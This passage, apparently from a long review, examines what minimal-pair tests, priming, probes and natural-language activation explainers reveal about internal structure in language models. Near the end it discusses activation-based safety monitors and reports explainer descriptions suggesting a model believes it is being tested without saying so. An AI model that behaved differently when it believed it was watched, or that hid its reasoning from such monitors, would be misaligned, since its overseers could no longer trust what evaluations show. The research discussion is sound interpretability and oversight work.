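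Behaviour can help show whether the brain uses the information a classifier finds in its activity. Mark Williams, Sabin Dang and Nancy Kanwisher (2007) scanned people while they judged shapes. A classifier could distinguish the categories of shape using activity in the early visual areas, and its accuracy didn't depend on whether the person answered correctly. It could also do so using activity in a later area, the lateral occipital complex, but only on trials where the person was right. This suggests that only the information in the later area guided the answers.

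Ritchie and colleagues consider this valuable but insufficient, because activity in an area can affect behaviour through later processing without representing what the classifier decodes from it. They want a psychological model that links how the patterns are arranged to what people do. In studies by Thomas Carlson and Ritchie, for example, people were quicker to categorise objects whose patterns lay further from the classifier's boundary between the categories, as a standard model of decision-making predicts. This makes it more plausible that the information is in a form the brain can use, though one area's patterns could still mirror those of another area that guides the behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues don't claim that such results are enough to establish what the brain represents.

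The same test would be useful for syntax. If a classifier could recover the tree for "I shot an elephant in my pajamas" from a listener's brain activity, its output should change when the listener switches readings, even though the words stay the same. It should also predict whether the listener will say that the elephant was wearing the pajamas, even when the context favours the other answer.

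## What language models' behaviour shows about their internal structure

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so researchers can test its grammar without asking it questions. They feed in "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". The model passes if "are" is more probable. Other versions of this minimal-pair test compare the probabilities of two whole sentences that differ in one small respect. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each calculated from the words before it. These probabilities are behavioural evidence because they are the model's output, although experimenters could not get them from a person.

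Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg ran an early version of the test in 2016, using sentences from Wikipedia and an older type of network that reads one word at a time. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reports that the network favoured the wrong verb form 6.78 per cent of the time. It did much worse than chance when four nouns of the wrong number stood between the subject and the verb. In 2019, Goldberg found that BERT, an early transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), made hardly any errors even with several such nouns in between.

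In 2020 Alex Warstadt and colleagues published BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences covering 67 kinds of contrast. The best model they tested, GPT-2, got 81.5 per cent right, compared with an estimated 88.6 per cent for an individual person. Researchers have since built similar sets for other languages. In *BLiMP-RO* (2026), which has 493 Romanian pairs, people were right 96 per cent of the time.

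Recent scores are often high but uneven. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests polarity items, words such as "ever" that need something like a negative ("No students have ever lived here", but not "Most students have ever lived here"). On 1,771 Dutch sentence pairs, six models averaged 87.9 per cent, compared with 96.3 per cent on an earlier multilingual set that tests agreement. On 47 Icelandic pairs, Gemma 27B scored 93.6 per cent and EuroLLM 9B only 6.4. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so something must lead EuroLLM to favour the wrong sentence regularly, perhaps simply how common one of the words is.

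### Shortcuts that also pass

If a simple regularity can produce a wrong score as consistent as that, it can also produce a right one. Here are three rules for choosing between "is" and "are", of which only the first uses the structure of the sentence:

| Words so far | Agree with the main noun of the subject | Agree with the nearest noun | Agree with the first noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys on the tables | are | are | are |
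| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | are |
| Near the keys, the cabinet | is | is | are |
| Near the keys, the lid of the boxes | is | are | are |

The famous cabinet example rules out the nearest-noun shortcut but not the first-noun shortcut. Only the last row distinguishes the structural rule from both.

A model might also rely on which words usually occur together. To test this, Kristina Gulordava and colleagues (2018) replaced the content words in their sentences with random words of the same grammatical form, which made the sentences meaningless but still grammatical. Their networks did only slightly worse on these than on the original sentences.

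Other shortcuts are harder to spot. In "The mother told the boys to behave themselves", "themselves" refers to the boys, and "boys" is the nearest noun. In "The mother promised the boys to behave herself", "herself" refers to the mother. Lee and Schuster found in 2022 that GPT-2 was almost always right about sentences of the first kind but performed at chance on the second, apparently because it relied on the nearest noun. Anyone who tested only the first kind would have concluded that GPT-2 had mastered the construction.

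Each control of this sort removes one shortcut, but a network could still pass them all by using a separate narrow rule for each construction, with no common mechanism for finding the subject. Minimal pairs also cannot distinguish the two grammars for the elephant sentence, because both allow the same strings. A good score on a well-designed set is strong evidence of conformity over the range of sentences in that set.

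### Why a bad sentence can be more probable than a good one

Some critics doubt that the probabilities a language model assigns to sentences reflect grammar. Chomsky pointed out in 1957 that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical although nobody was likely to say it. Evelina Leivada and colleagues argue that if a model's probabilities reflected grammar, there should be a cut-off with grammatical sentences above it and ungrammatical ones below, because people can judge a sentence without comparing it with another.

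Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) reply in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that a sentence's probability depends on two things: how likely anyone is to express that message, and whether they express it without an error. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is about a single moon emerging, that one in 10 million is about several moons emerging, and that speakers get the verb ending wrong once in 1,000 times. We can multiply these numbers:

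| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| The moon emerges | 1 in 1,000 |
| The moon emerge | 1 in 1 million |
| The moons emerge | 1 in 10 million |
| The moons emerges | 1 in 10 billion |

Suppose a grammatical sentence is 1,000 times as probable as an ungrammatical one with the same message, but the ungrammatical sentence about one moon is ten times as probable as the grammatical sentence about several. Then no probability cut-off can separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. GPT-2 in fact gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge".

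Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In the English sets, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B gave the good sentence the higher probability in about 80 per cent of pairs. When they mixed all the sentences together, a randomly chosen good sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen bad one at most 75 per cent of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. They also used sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*, including those that Sprouse and colleagues had tested on people. Pairs with a bigger difference in people's ratings tended to have a bigger difference in probability.

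This is a good answer to the demand for a cut-off, because grammatical sentences can be arbitrarily long and therefore arbitrarily improbable. Any model that gives an ungrammatical sentence a probability above zero must rank it above infinitely many grammatical ones. But a minimal pair is then a good test of grammar only to the extent that its two sentences match in meaning. The calculation also describes how people produce text rather than how a model works, so a model that accurately captured the statistics of text would give these probabilities whether or not it had a separate mechanism for grammar.

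### Asking the model for a judgement

Researchers can also ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, much as linguists ask speakers. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues tried this in 2023 with three versions of GPT-3. The models scored poorly, though above chance, and tended to answer yes. When another group tested the same sentences as minimal pairs, language models were nearly perfect on most of the constructions.

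Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found more generally that models' answers were less accurate than the probabilities they assigned. The two agreed less as the question moved further from word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks a grammatical generalisation. To say correctly whether a sentence is grammatical, a model needs to have learned how people use the word "grammatical" as well as the grammar itself.

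This disadvantage seems to disappear in larger models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared the two methods in 21 models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used 670 pairs from BLiMP and 378 from *Linguistic Inquiry*. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when tested on probabilities, while the larger ones did better when asked. But the two methods often differed on which pairs a model got right. Their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

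Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers are reports on its own probabilities. The answers might match the probabilities simply because both are mostly correct, so the researchers compared pairs of models that differed only in the random numbers from which training had started. If a model had special access to its own probabilities, its answers should predict them better than they predict the other model's. The researchers found no such advantage.

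Devitt rejected the idea that speakers' judgements are the "voice of competence", and his alternative fits these models rather well. Their answers seem to be opinions about English, not readings of the mechanism that predicts the next word. The answers can still be useful, since the larger models' opinions are quite accurate, but a researcher who wants to study that mechanism should start with the model's predictions.

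### Priming in language models

Branigan and Pickering preferred priming to judgements as evidence about people, and researchers can use it on models too. They calculate the probability of a target sentence, such as "The girl gave a book to the boy", after a prime with the same structure ("The rock star sold some cocaine to an agent") and after one with the alternative structure ("The rock star sold an agent some cocaine"). If the target is more probable after the first prime, the model shows structural priming.

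Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, concludes from priming experiments that abstract structure affects models' predictions. Other factors matter too, as they do in people. Arabella Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues found in 2022 that priming in transformers depended partly on meaning. Testing for priming between languages can at least rule out repeated words as the cause. James Michaelov and colleagues reported in 2023 that, in models trained on several languages, a sentence in one language could make the matching structure more probable in another.

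The linking hypothesis is no safer here than it was with people. "Sold some cocaine to an agent" and "gave a book to the boy" share a tree, but they also have nearly the same sequence of word types, and transformers are very good at continuing a pattern that has just appeared in their input. Frank and Yang reproduced brain rhythms from such sequences using lists of numbers for individual words, without combining the words into phrases. A model might likewise show priming because the word types match, even if it doesn't represent the tree.

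### Different routes to the same place

A system can pass a test that looks only one step ahead without keeping track of the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until all are full. A move is legal if the column has room. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

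Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations in two ways. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the model should allow the same continuations after both, just as a model of English should allow the same main verbs after "The keys to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinets". If the sequences lead to different positions and a continuation is legal in only one, the model should allow it only there.

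The researchers trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys between the 4,580 intersections of Manhattan. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest if traffic changed the length of each street, and a third from random wandering. The last column of the table shows the results when they replaced a model's turn with a random legal one about a tenth of the time.

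| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Treats two routes to the same place alike | Finds the continuations that separate two places | Completes a valid journey despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest in changing traffic | nearly 100% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random | nearly 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The first model found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of journeys without detours. None of these journeys was in its training data, so it could not have memorised them. Yet it behaved as if the same corner were a different place depending on how the taxi had got there. When the researchers drew a map from the routes of the third model, the best of the three, it contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. They then took correct routes and added random errors at the same rate as the model's.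 The map drawn from these routes matched Manhattan's streets much more closely, so the model's errors were not just random.

Results in other domains were similar. Two models of the board game Othello looked equally good on the usual tests, but only the one trained on artificial games passed the new ones. The other, trained on championship games, failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves on it. GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues fixed the answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. It scored only 0.21 out of 1 for treating such sets alike.

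These tests are much stricter than counting legal moves, but they still measure conformity. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model will reproduce the true map exactly if, after every possible sequence, it allows all the legal next steps and no others. Their tests therefore check only outputs, though they reveal errors that an average over ordinary journeys hides. A model could pass and still have a different internal state for each route to the same corner, as long as its outputs were the same for all of them. The method also assumes a world with a finite number of states, which doesn't fit a language whose clauses can nest without limit.

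### Teaching a network something new

Evans suggested teaching a speaker a new word and seeing which sentences the speaker then understands. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) run a similar test on neural networks. They train an already trained network a little further on a small new task, then see how it generalises to new cases. If the network has learned the structure behind its original data, it should use that structure to generalise.

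Their main example comes from astronomy. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the masses of the sun and the planet and on the distance r between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues then trained it on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the forces in 10,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. For a comparison model that started from the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every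 time.

Researchers gave every Othello board position a random label of 0 or 1 and trained networks on a few examples. A network that generalises according to the board position should give the same label to two games that reach the same position. On a scale from 0 to 1, a transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 on this test, and one with no previous training scored 0.71. The pretrained network was also worse at giving different positions different labels (0.62 against 0.84). It seems to have grouped positions partly by which moves were legal next, which is all it had needed to predict. When the researchers trained another Othello network to reconstruct the board itself, it often produced an incorrect board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the correct one.

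Evidence from learning has the same limitation here as it had with Evans's speaker. A network might use a structure to make predictions but not to learn a new task, so poor generalisation doesn't prove that the structure is missing.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific explanation for the planetary result. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network began training with no information about which positions were close together. It learned the layout of space only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly calculate a force.

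Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many earlier positions each network could use. They then tried to read two kinds of quantity from the activations. A score of 1 means a perfect fit:

| Earlier positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With a long history, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler might have done. With only two positions it has too little to fit an ellipse to, and it seems to calculate something like Newton's force. The Keplerian network was actually the better predictor. So a network that fails a test for Newton's laws may have learned another structure that suits its task, and the behavioural test only reveals that it isn't the one the researcher had in mind. (How far such scores show what a network uses is a separate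 question.)

### The same outputs from different networks

By Anderson's theorem, a system with a different kind of representation can in principle match another's behaviour. For neural networks, this can be shown with a little algebra. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) study two-layer linear networks. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁ to give the hidden activation W₁x. The second multiplies that by another weight matrix, W₂, to give the output W₂W₁x.

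If we replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix, the hidden activation becomes AW₁x. The output is W₂A⁻¹AW₁x, which is still W₂W₁x because A⁻¹ undoes A.

As an example, take a network that receives two numbers, a and b, and returns their sum and their difference. Call its hidden numbers p and q. Three versions of it, each related to the others by some choice of A, are:

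| Network | Hidden numbers p and q | Outputs | Hidden numbers for a = 5, b = 3 | Outputs for a = 5, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | a and b | p + q and p − q | 5 and 3 | 8 and 2 |
| Second | a + b and a − b | p and q | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 |
| Third | 2a + b and a + b | q and 2p − 3q | 13 and 8 | 8 and 2 |

The first network copies its input in the first layer and does the arithmetic in the second. The second network does the arithmetic in the first layer and then copies the result. The matrix A that converts the first network into the third has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and one of the third network's hidden numbers is neither an input nor an output. All three networks give the same output for every input, so their outputs cannot show which network produced them.

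The networks also differ in which inputs they represent as similar. If we plot the hidden numbers for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) as arrows, the arrows are at right angles in the first two networks and only about 18 degrees apart in the third. Researchers often compare brains and networks by measuring such similarities, and here the measurements would differ even though the networks behave identically.

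Braun and colleagues show how much a network's internal activations can vary while its classifications stay the same. They altered the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits until its activations for 1,024 images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still put every image in its training set into the same class as before.

Such differences can also arise without a researcher setting out to create them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using networks that take the coordinates of a point and return its colour, so running one on every point produces a picture. The first network draws a skull and comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Kumar and colleagues converted it into a standard layered form, gave a second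 network the same layout with random weights, and trained the second network conventionally until it drew the same skull.

Each neuron in these networks also responds to every point, so researchers can plot its activity as a picture too. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons form an irregular patchwork, with no symmetry until the output. When the researchers varied single weights in the bred network, some of the changes opened the mouth or closed one eye. In the trained network, changing any weight only distorted the skull.

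This is close to the contrast between Evans's word theory and his list theory. The bred network embodies the face's symmetry because it has something like one mechanism for both halves, while the trained network conforms to the symmetry because it draws each half correctly. The researchers found similar disorder in the trained network when they looked at combinations of neurons instead of single ones. How much this tells us about language models is unclear, since the work concerns a few small pictures and Kumar and colleagues don't claim that conventional training must always give this result.

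### What limits the mimicry

The three arithmetic networks are equivalent only while nothing disturbs them. If the weight from p to the first output rises by 0.1 in each, that output is wrong by 0.1 times p. With inputs of 5 and 3, the error is 0.5 in the first network, 0.8 in the second and 1.3 in the third. Braun and colleagues prove that the linear networks that best withstand random changes in their weights all represent inputs with the same pattern of similarities, so their activations can differ only by a rotation or a reflection.

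Noise in the input and accuracy on new examples don't narrow the possibilities in this way, because networks that compute the same function respond identically to any input. So robustness can link behaviour to internal structure only if there is independent reason to think that evolution or training favoured networks that tolerate internal noise. Braun and colleagues think this might explain why brains and artificial networks often have similar representations, but they warn against assuming it.

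Limited space also constrains a network's internal structure, but it still leaves room for a great deal of duplication. A network can't store a separate response to every English sentence, so one that handles new sentences well must reuse something. But the taxi models handle new journeys without anything like a coherent map, and the two skull networks have the same layout, so the patchwork one needed no more space than the other.

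A network's behaviour is often most informative outside the range of its original training. The skull networks cannot be tested this way, because the picture already includes every point they were meant to draw. Kumar and colleagues expect the bred network to learn new faces more easily. The effects of changing single weights make this plausible, but a more direct test would be to train both networks on half of a new face and see which one completed it.

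Researchers can always test a language model on more inputs. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 to add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it correctly answered nine in all three attempts. When they asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time. They take this as evidence that GPT-3 used different mechanisms for counting different things. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Its training may have produced a single counting mechanism or better versions of several, and we would expect correct answers about both pencils and chickens in either case.

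## What it shows that a structure can be decoded from a network

GPT-4's correct answers about pencils and chickens could not show whether it counts both with one mechanism, but researchers can also look at a network's activations. The usual way is to train a probe. Suppose we want to know whether a layer distinguishes nouns from other words:

1. Run the network on several thousand sentences and save the layer's activation for every word.
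2. Label each word as a noun or not.
3. Train a small model to predict the label from the activation alone. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and answers "noun" if the total is high enough. Training changes these weights and leaves the network as it was.
4. Test the probe on new sentences.

If the probe is accurate, nouns can be decoded from that layer. A tree is harder to decode because it consists of relations between words rather than labels on single words.

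### A tree made of distances

John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe in 2019. It uses dependency trees, in which words attach directly to other words instead of to phrases. In "I shot an elephant", "I" and "elephant" attach to "shot", and "an" attaches to "elephant". The distance between two words is the number of links between them, so "I" and "an" are three links apart.

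Call the activations of two words hᵢ and hⱼ. Training looks for a grid of weights, B, such that for every pair of words

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between them

To calculate the left side, subtract one activation from the other, multiply by B to get a new list of numbers, square each number and add up the squares. Here is a made-up example in which each activation has four numbers and B simply drops the last one:

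| Word | Activation | After B |
|---|---|---|
| shot | 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| I | 1, 0, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| elephant | 0, 1, 0, 9 | 0, 1, 0 |
| an | 0, 1, 1, 4 | 0, 1, 1 |

The difference between "I" and "an" is (1, −1, −1), and the squares add up to 3, as they should. For "shot" and "an" they add up to 2. The fourth number might be related to meaning, and the probe doesn't use it. In a real network the relevant information is spread over hundreds or thousands of numbers, and B has to pick out the right combinations.

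Squared distances are needed because ordinary distances can't fit most trees. If three words depend on one verb, each is one link from the verb and two links from each of the others. With ordinary distances, each pair would have to lie on opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for all three pairs. With squared distances, every link can have length one and its own direction at right angles to the rest, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them.

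Real probes only approximate these distances. To get a tree, a program joins the closest words first, skips any link that would close a loop, and stops when all the words are connected. The probe's score is the share of correct links. Linking each word to its neighbour would get two of the three links in "I shot an elephant", and about 49 per cent in the newspaper text that Hewitt and Manning used. Their probe got 82.5 per cent from the large version of BERT, and about 60 per cent from a network that had learned about individual words but combined them using random weights.

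Finding grammatical information in BERT was striking in 2019 because nobody had trained the model on syntax trees. Such a finding would not be surprising today.

### The inference from decoding

Many people concluded that BERT represents syntax. Their reasoning has several steps:

1. The probe recovers the trees of new sentences much better than the baselines do.
2. The probe is too simple to work out the trees by itself.
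3. The identity and position of the words don't explain its success.
4. So the network has computed the trees, and its activations carry them in a form that is easy to read.
5. A network that learned only to predict words would not carry trees in this form unless it used them.
6. So the network represents the trees.

The words "easy to read" in step 4 are essential because a probe can show only that the network has made the tree easier to extract. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a network calculates its activations from the sentence, so the activations can't contain more information about the tree than the sentence does. A good enough parser could recover the tree from the words alone.

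### When the probe does the work

Also in 2019, Hewitt and Percy Liang devised control tasks to test step 2. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "elephant" might always be 7 and "shot" always 12, and trained a probe to predict the labels. The network can't have learned labels that the researchers had just made up, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them itself.

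They tried this on a network called ELMo, with parts of speech as the real labels. A linear probe got about 97 per cent of the real labels right and 71 per cent of the random ones. A probe that was itself a small neural network did no better on the real labels, but it got about 93 per cent of the random ones right. The second probe's high score on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since the probe could have learned nearly as much about any arbitrary property of words.

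The usual reply is to keep probes linear, though 71 per cent is not negligible. The structural probe has a better defence. It compares only two words at a time, but the same two words can be one link apart in one sentence and four in another. A memorised list of words can't determine the distance, so the probe has to get that information from the activations.

### When the words give the tree away

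A probe might still do well by guessing. "An" nearly always attaches to a noun just after it, and "elephant" is a likely object of "shoot". Such clues were enough to reach 60 per cent with the random-weight network, which had not learned to combine words.

In 2021, Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell examined whether probes for syntax also rely on word meaning. They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences and tested them on grammatical nonsense with invented words, in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Scores fell for every model, by an average of 15.4 percentage points for one of the probes. With BERT, that probe's lead over the baselines shrank by about half. Most of the probes still beat the baselines. The drop could also exaggerate the probes' reliance on meaning, because invented words may confuse the network as well as the probe. The ordinary scores seem to reflect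 both syntax and guesses based on meaning.

A cleaner test would keep the words of the sentence the same. A network computes the same activations every time it reads "I shot an elephant in my pajamas" on its own, so the probe always returns the same tree. But an experimenter could precede it with a sentence about an animal that steals clothes or about a hunter who gets out of bed. If the probe then placed "pajamas" closer to "elephant" after the first and closer to "shot" after the second, the words of the sentence couldn't explain the change.

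### Information that nothing uses

Step 5 is the weakest. The three small networks described earlier take two numbers, a and b, and return their sum and difference. A linear probe can recover 3a + 7b perfectly from all of them. With inputs of 5 and 3, the first network's hidden numbers are 5 and 3, and the probe computes 3 × 5 + 7 × 3 = 36. The third network's hidden numbers are 13 and 8, and a different probe computes 11 × 8 − 4 × 13, which is also 36. Neither network uses 3a + 7b to produce the sum or difference.

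This happens in larger networks too. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues reported in 2021 that probes could recover grammatical properties, such as tense, from networks whose task didn't require them. (Neuroscientists have the same problem with classifiers that decode information the brain may not use.)

Quine's problem of which tree to choose also applies to probes. In the phrase "in my pajamas", some linguists say that "in" depends on "pajamas", and others say that "pajamas" depends on "in". A simple rule converts one kind of tree into the other, so a probe may well find both. Artur Kulmizev and colleagues compared the two conventions in 13 languages in 2020, and the probe generally fitted the first one better. Trees of that kind may just be easier for a probe to fit, since the advantage varied with how much the two kinds of tree differed in shape, so the result doesn't establish that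 the networks' own representations are closer to that convention.

The direct way to test whether a network uses a structure is to alter the network's activations. A simpler check is to see whether models whose syntax trees are easier to decode are also better at grammar.

### Do better trees go with better grammar?

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), Agarwal, Jian and colleagues made this comparison for 32 models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, RoBERTa and T5. Manning, who had helped invent the structural probe, was one of the four researchers.

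The researchers trained three probes on nearly 40,000 newspaper sentences. The first was the structural probe, and the second was a variant that can only rotate the activations and stretch or shrink them along each direction. The third predicts which word each word depends on, so it also has to get the direction of the link right. They subtracted each word's initial list of numbers from its later activations to reduce the influence of word meaning. They then ran the probes on the grammatical sentences in BLiMP, the large set of minimal pairs, and checked whether a model's probe score predicted how many pairs the model got right.

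For the structural probe, the results were:

| BLiMP pairs | Change in BLiMP score for each extra 10 points of probe score | Share of the variation between models explained |
|---|---|---|
| All | +1.3 points | 5% |
| Words like "themselves" | +1.7 points | 27% |
| Subject and verb agreement | −1.1 points | 1% |
| Questions and other moved phrases | −0.3 points | none |

Only the result for words like "themselves" was statistically significant, and the probe for the direction of links had no overall effect. Models with higher probe scores did slightly worse on subject-verb agreement, where one would most expect a tree to help, though the difference could easily be chance.

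A good model might have both better grammar and more orderly activations without one causing the other. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe, which recovers how similar two words are according to an older system that ignores context. This similarity has nothing to do with syntax, yet the control probe's scores predicted how well models handled irregular word forms. The researchers conclude that the result for "themselves" may also be a fluke. But that result remained when they included the control probe in the same calculation, so it could be genuine.

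A score for the whole tree includes many links that don't matter to a given pair, so the researchers checked for the one link that should matter, such as the link between subject and verb, in four difficult sets of pairs. In three of these sets, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40 to 60 per cent of the time. This is about what coincidence would produce. If each were right 70 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, they would match 58 per cent of the time. Within single models, sentences from pairs that the model got right seldom had better trees than sentences from pairs it got wrong. At least five models showed a reliable difference in that direction in only 8 of the 67 sets.

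This result is good evidence against using a probe score to measure a model's grammatical ability, but much weaker evidence that models don't use trees. A network could identify the subject correctly and still choose the wrong verb form, or choose the right form by matching the verb to the nearest noun. It could also use a tree that linguists have not thought of, or store a tree in a form that these probes can't detect. With only 32 models, the study could have missed a modest correlation. Even a strong correlation would not have shown that the trees caused the good grammar, since the researchers altered nothing inside the models.

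### Readers that answer in English

A probe can only answer the question its designers had in mind. Newer tools describe an activation in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model they are studying:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation where it would normally receive a word, and writes a short description.
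2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

Training doesn't require anyone to label what an activation means. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), both copies first train on summaries, written by the language model Claude, of the text before each activation. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to the style of these summaries, because otherwise the two copies might develop a code that people couldn't read. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation between activations.

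Anthropic, which makes Claude, has practical reasons to want such a tool. Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) announced in December that the company's interpretability team had shifted from trying to understand networks completely to doing research that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less by reading what they write. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team does not yet trust them as the main safeguard.

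Another of its tools, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts it finds in a layer instead of describing them in sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that, among other changes, filters out spurious words. In their tests, this version finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. But filtering out spurious words requires some way of recognising them, which is harder still when the output is a fluent paragraph.

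### Telling a reading from an invention

A verbaliser is about the worst probe by the standard of control tasks, because it is a whole language model. Researchers kept probes simple so that the probes couldn't work out the answer themselves. If an activation contains only "Dallas" and "state capital", the verbaliser can infer Texas from its own knowledge, whether or not the original model had inferred it.

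Training does little to prevent this. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) writes the aim of training as making this quantity as large as possible:

cos(AR(AV(h)), h)

Here h is the activation, AV(h) is the verbaliser's text and AR(AV(h)) is the reconstruction. The cosine is 1 when the reconstruction points in the same direction as the original. The formula does not measure whether the text is true.

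A description can identify a state correctly and still be wrong about what the state does. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description which says that a state responds to apologetic words, such as "unfortunately", and that its purpose is to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from the listed words alone. Replacing the purpose with a false one, such as guessing the reader's social class, would then change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

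In practice, false details are very common. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues checked the claims made by four publicly released verbalisers against the text the original model had processed. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. When the researchers trained three systems themselves, unsupported claims became more common and the writing got worse as the reconstructions improved.

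The descriptions were still informative enough that a separate language model, given only a description, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. One example suggests how both results can be true. The text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but two look rather like "Grizzell", which may be enough to help the reconstructor.

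Lek and colleagues also used a control that would suit research on syntax. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" contain the same words, so a description that mentions only Alice, Bob and a book can't show who lent it. They measured how much better a reader model answered such questions with the right description than with one from a closely related text. The advantage grew during training, so the descriptions increasingly included details specific to the text, not just its topic.

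Checking claims against the text has a limit, because a model's activations may contain information that the text doesn't mention. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) therefore looked for information that the activations might contain but the model can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay writer. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, it judged more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. A verbaliser that merely made up plausible details would be unlikely to produce that result. Still, the result shows only that the information can be decoded, and Qwen might never use it.

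Bazzani and Mossing also ran a test that comes closer to showing what information the model uses. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again. If the answer changed, the mark had misled Qwen, and a good description of its activation should include that. The comparison gives researchers a record, independent of the description, of why the model answered as it did.

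The descriptions got better at this early in training and then stopped improving, and the researchers tried changing the method without success. They suggest that the activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that such descriptions gave no advantage over just reading the transcript when predicting how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour.

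Rewarding true claims during a short final stage of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate. But the judge could reward only claims it could check against the text, so claims about why the model did something, which matter most for safety, would still go unchecked.

One such claim is that a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 even when the model had not mentioned a test, and found fewer of them when the prompts were more realistic. The descriptions therefore can't be pure invention, because something in the activations must have changed. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, a state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looks would have changed in the same way. One could separate these explanations by giving the model realistic prompts that are openly tests and artificial-looking prompts that are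 genuine requests, then checking which ones the verbaliser describes as tests.

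## What interventions inside a network show

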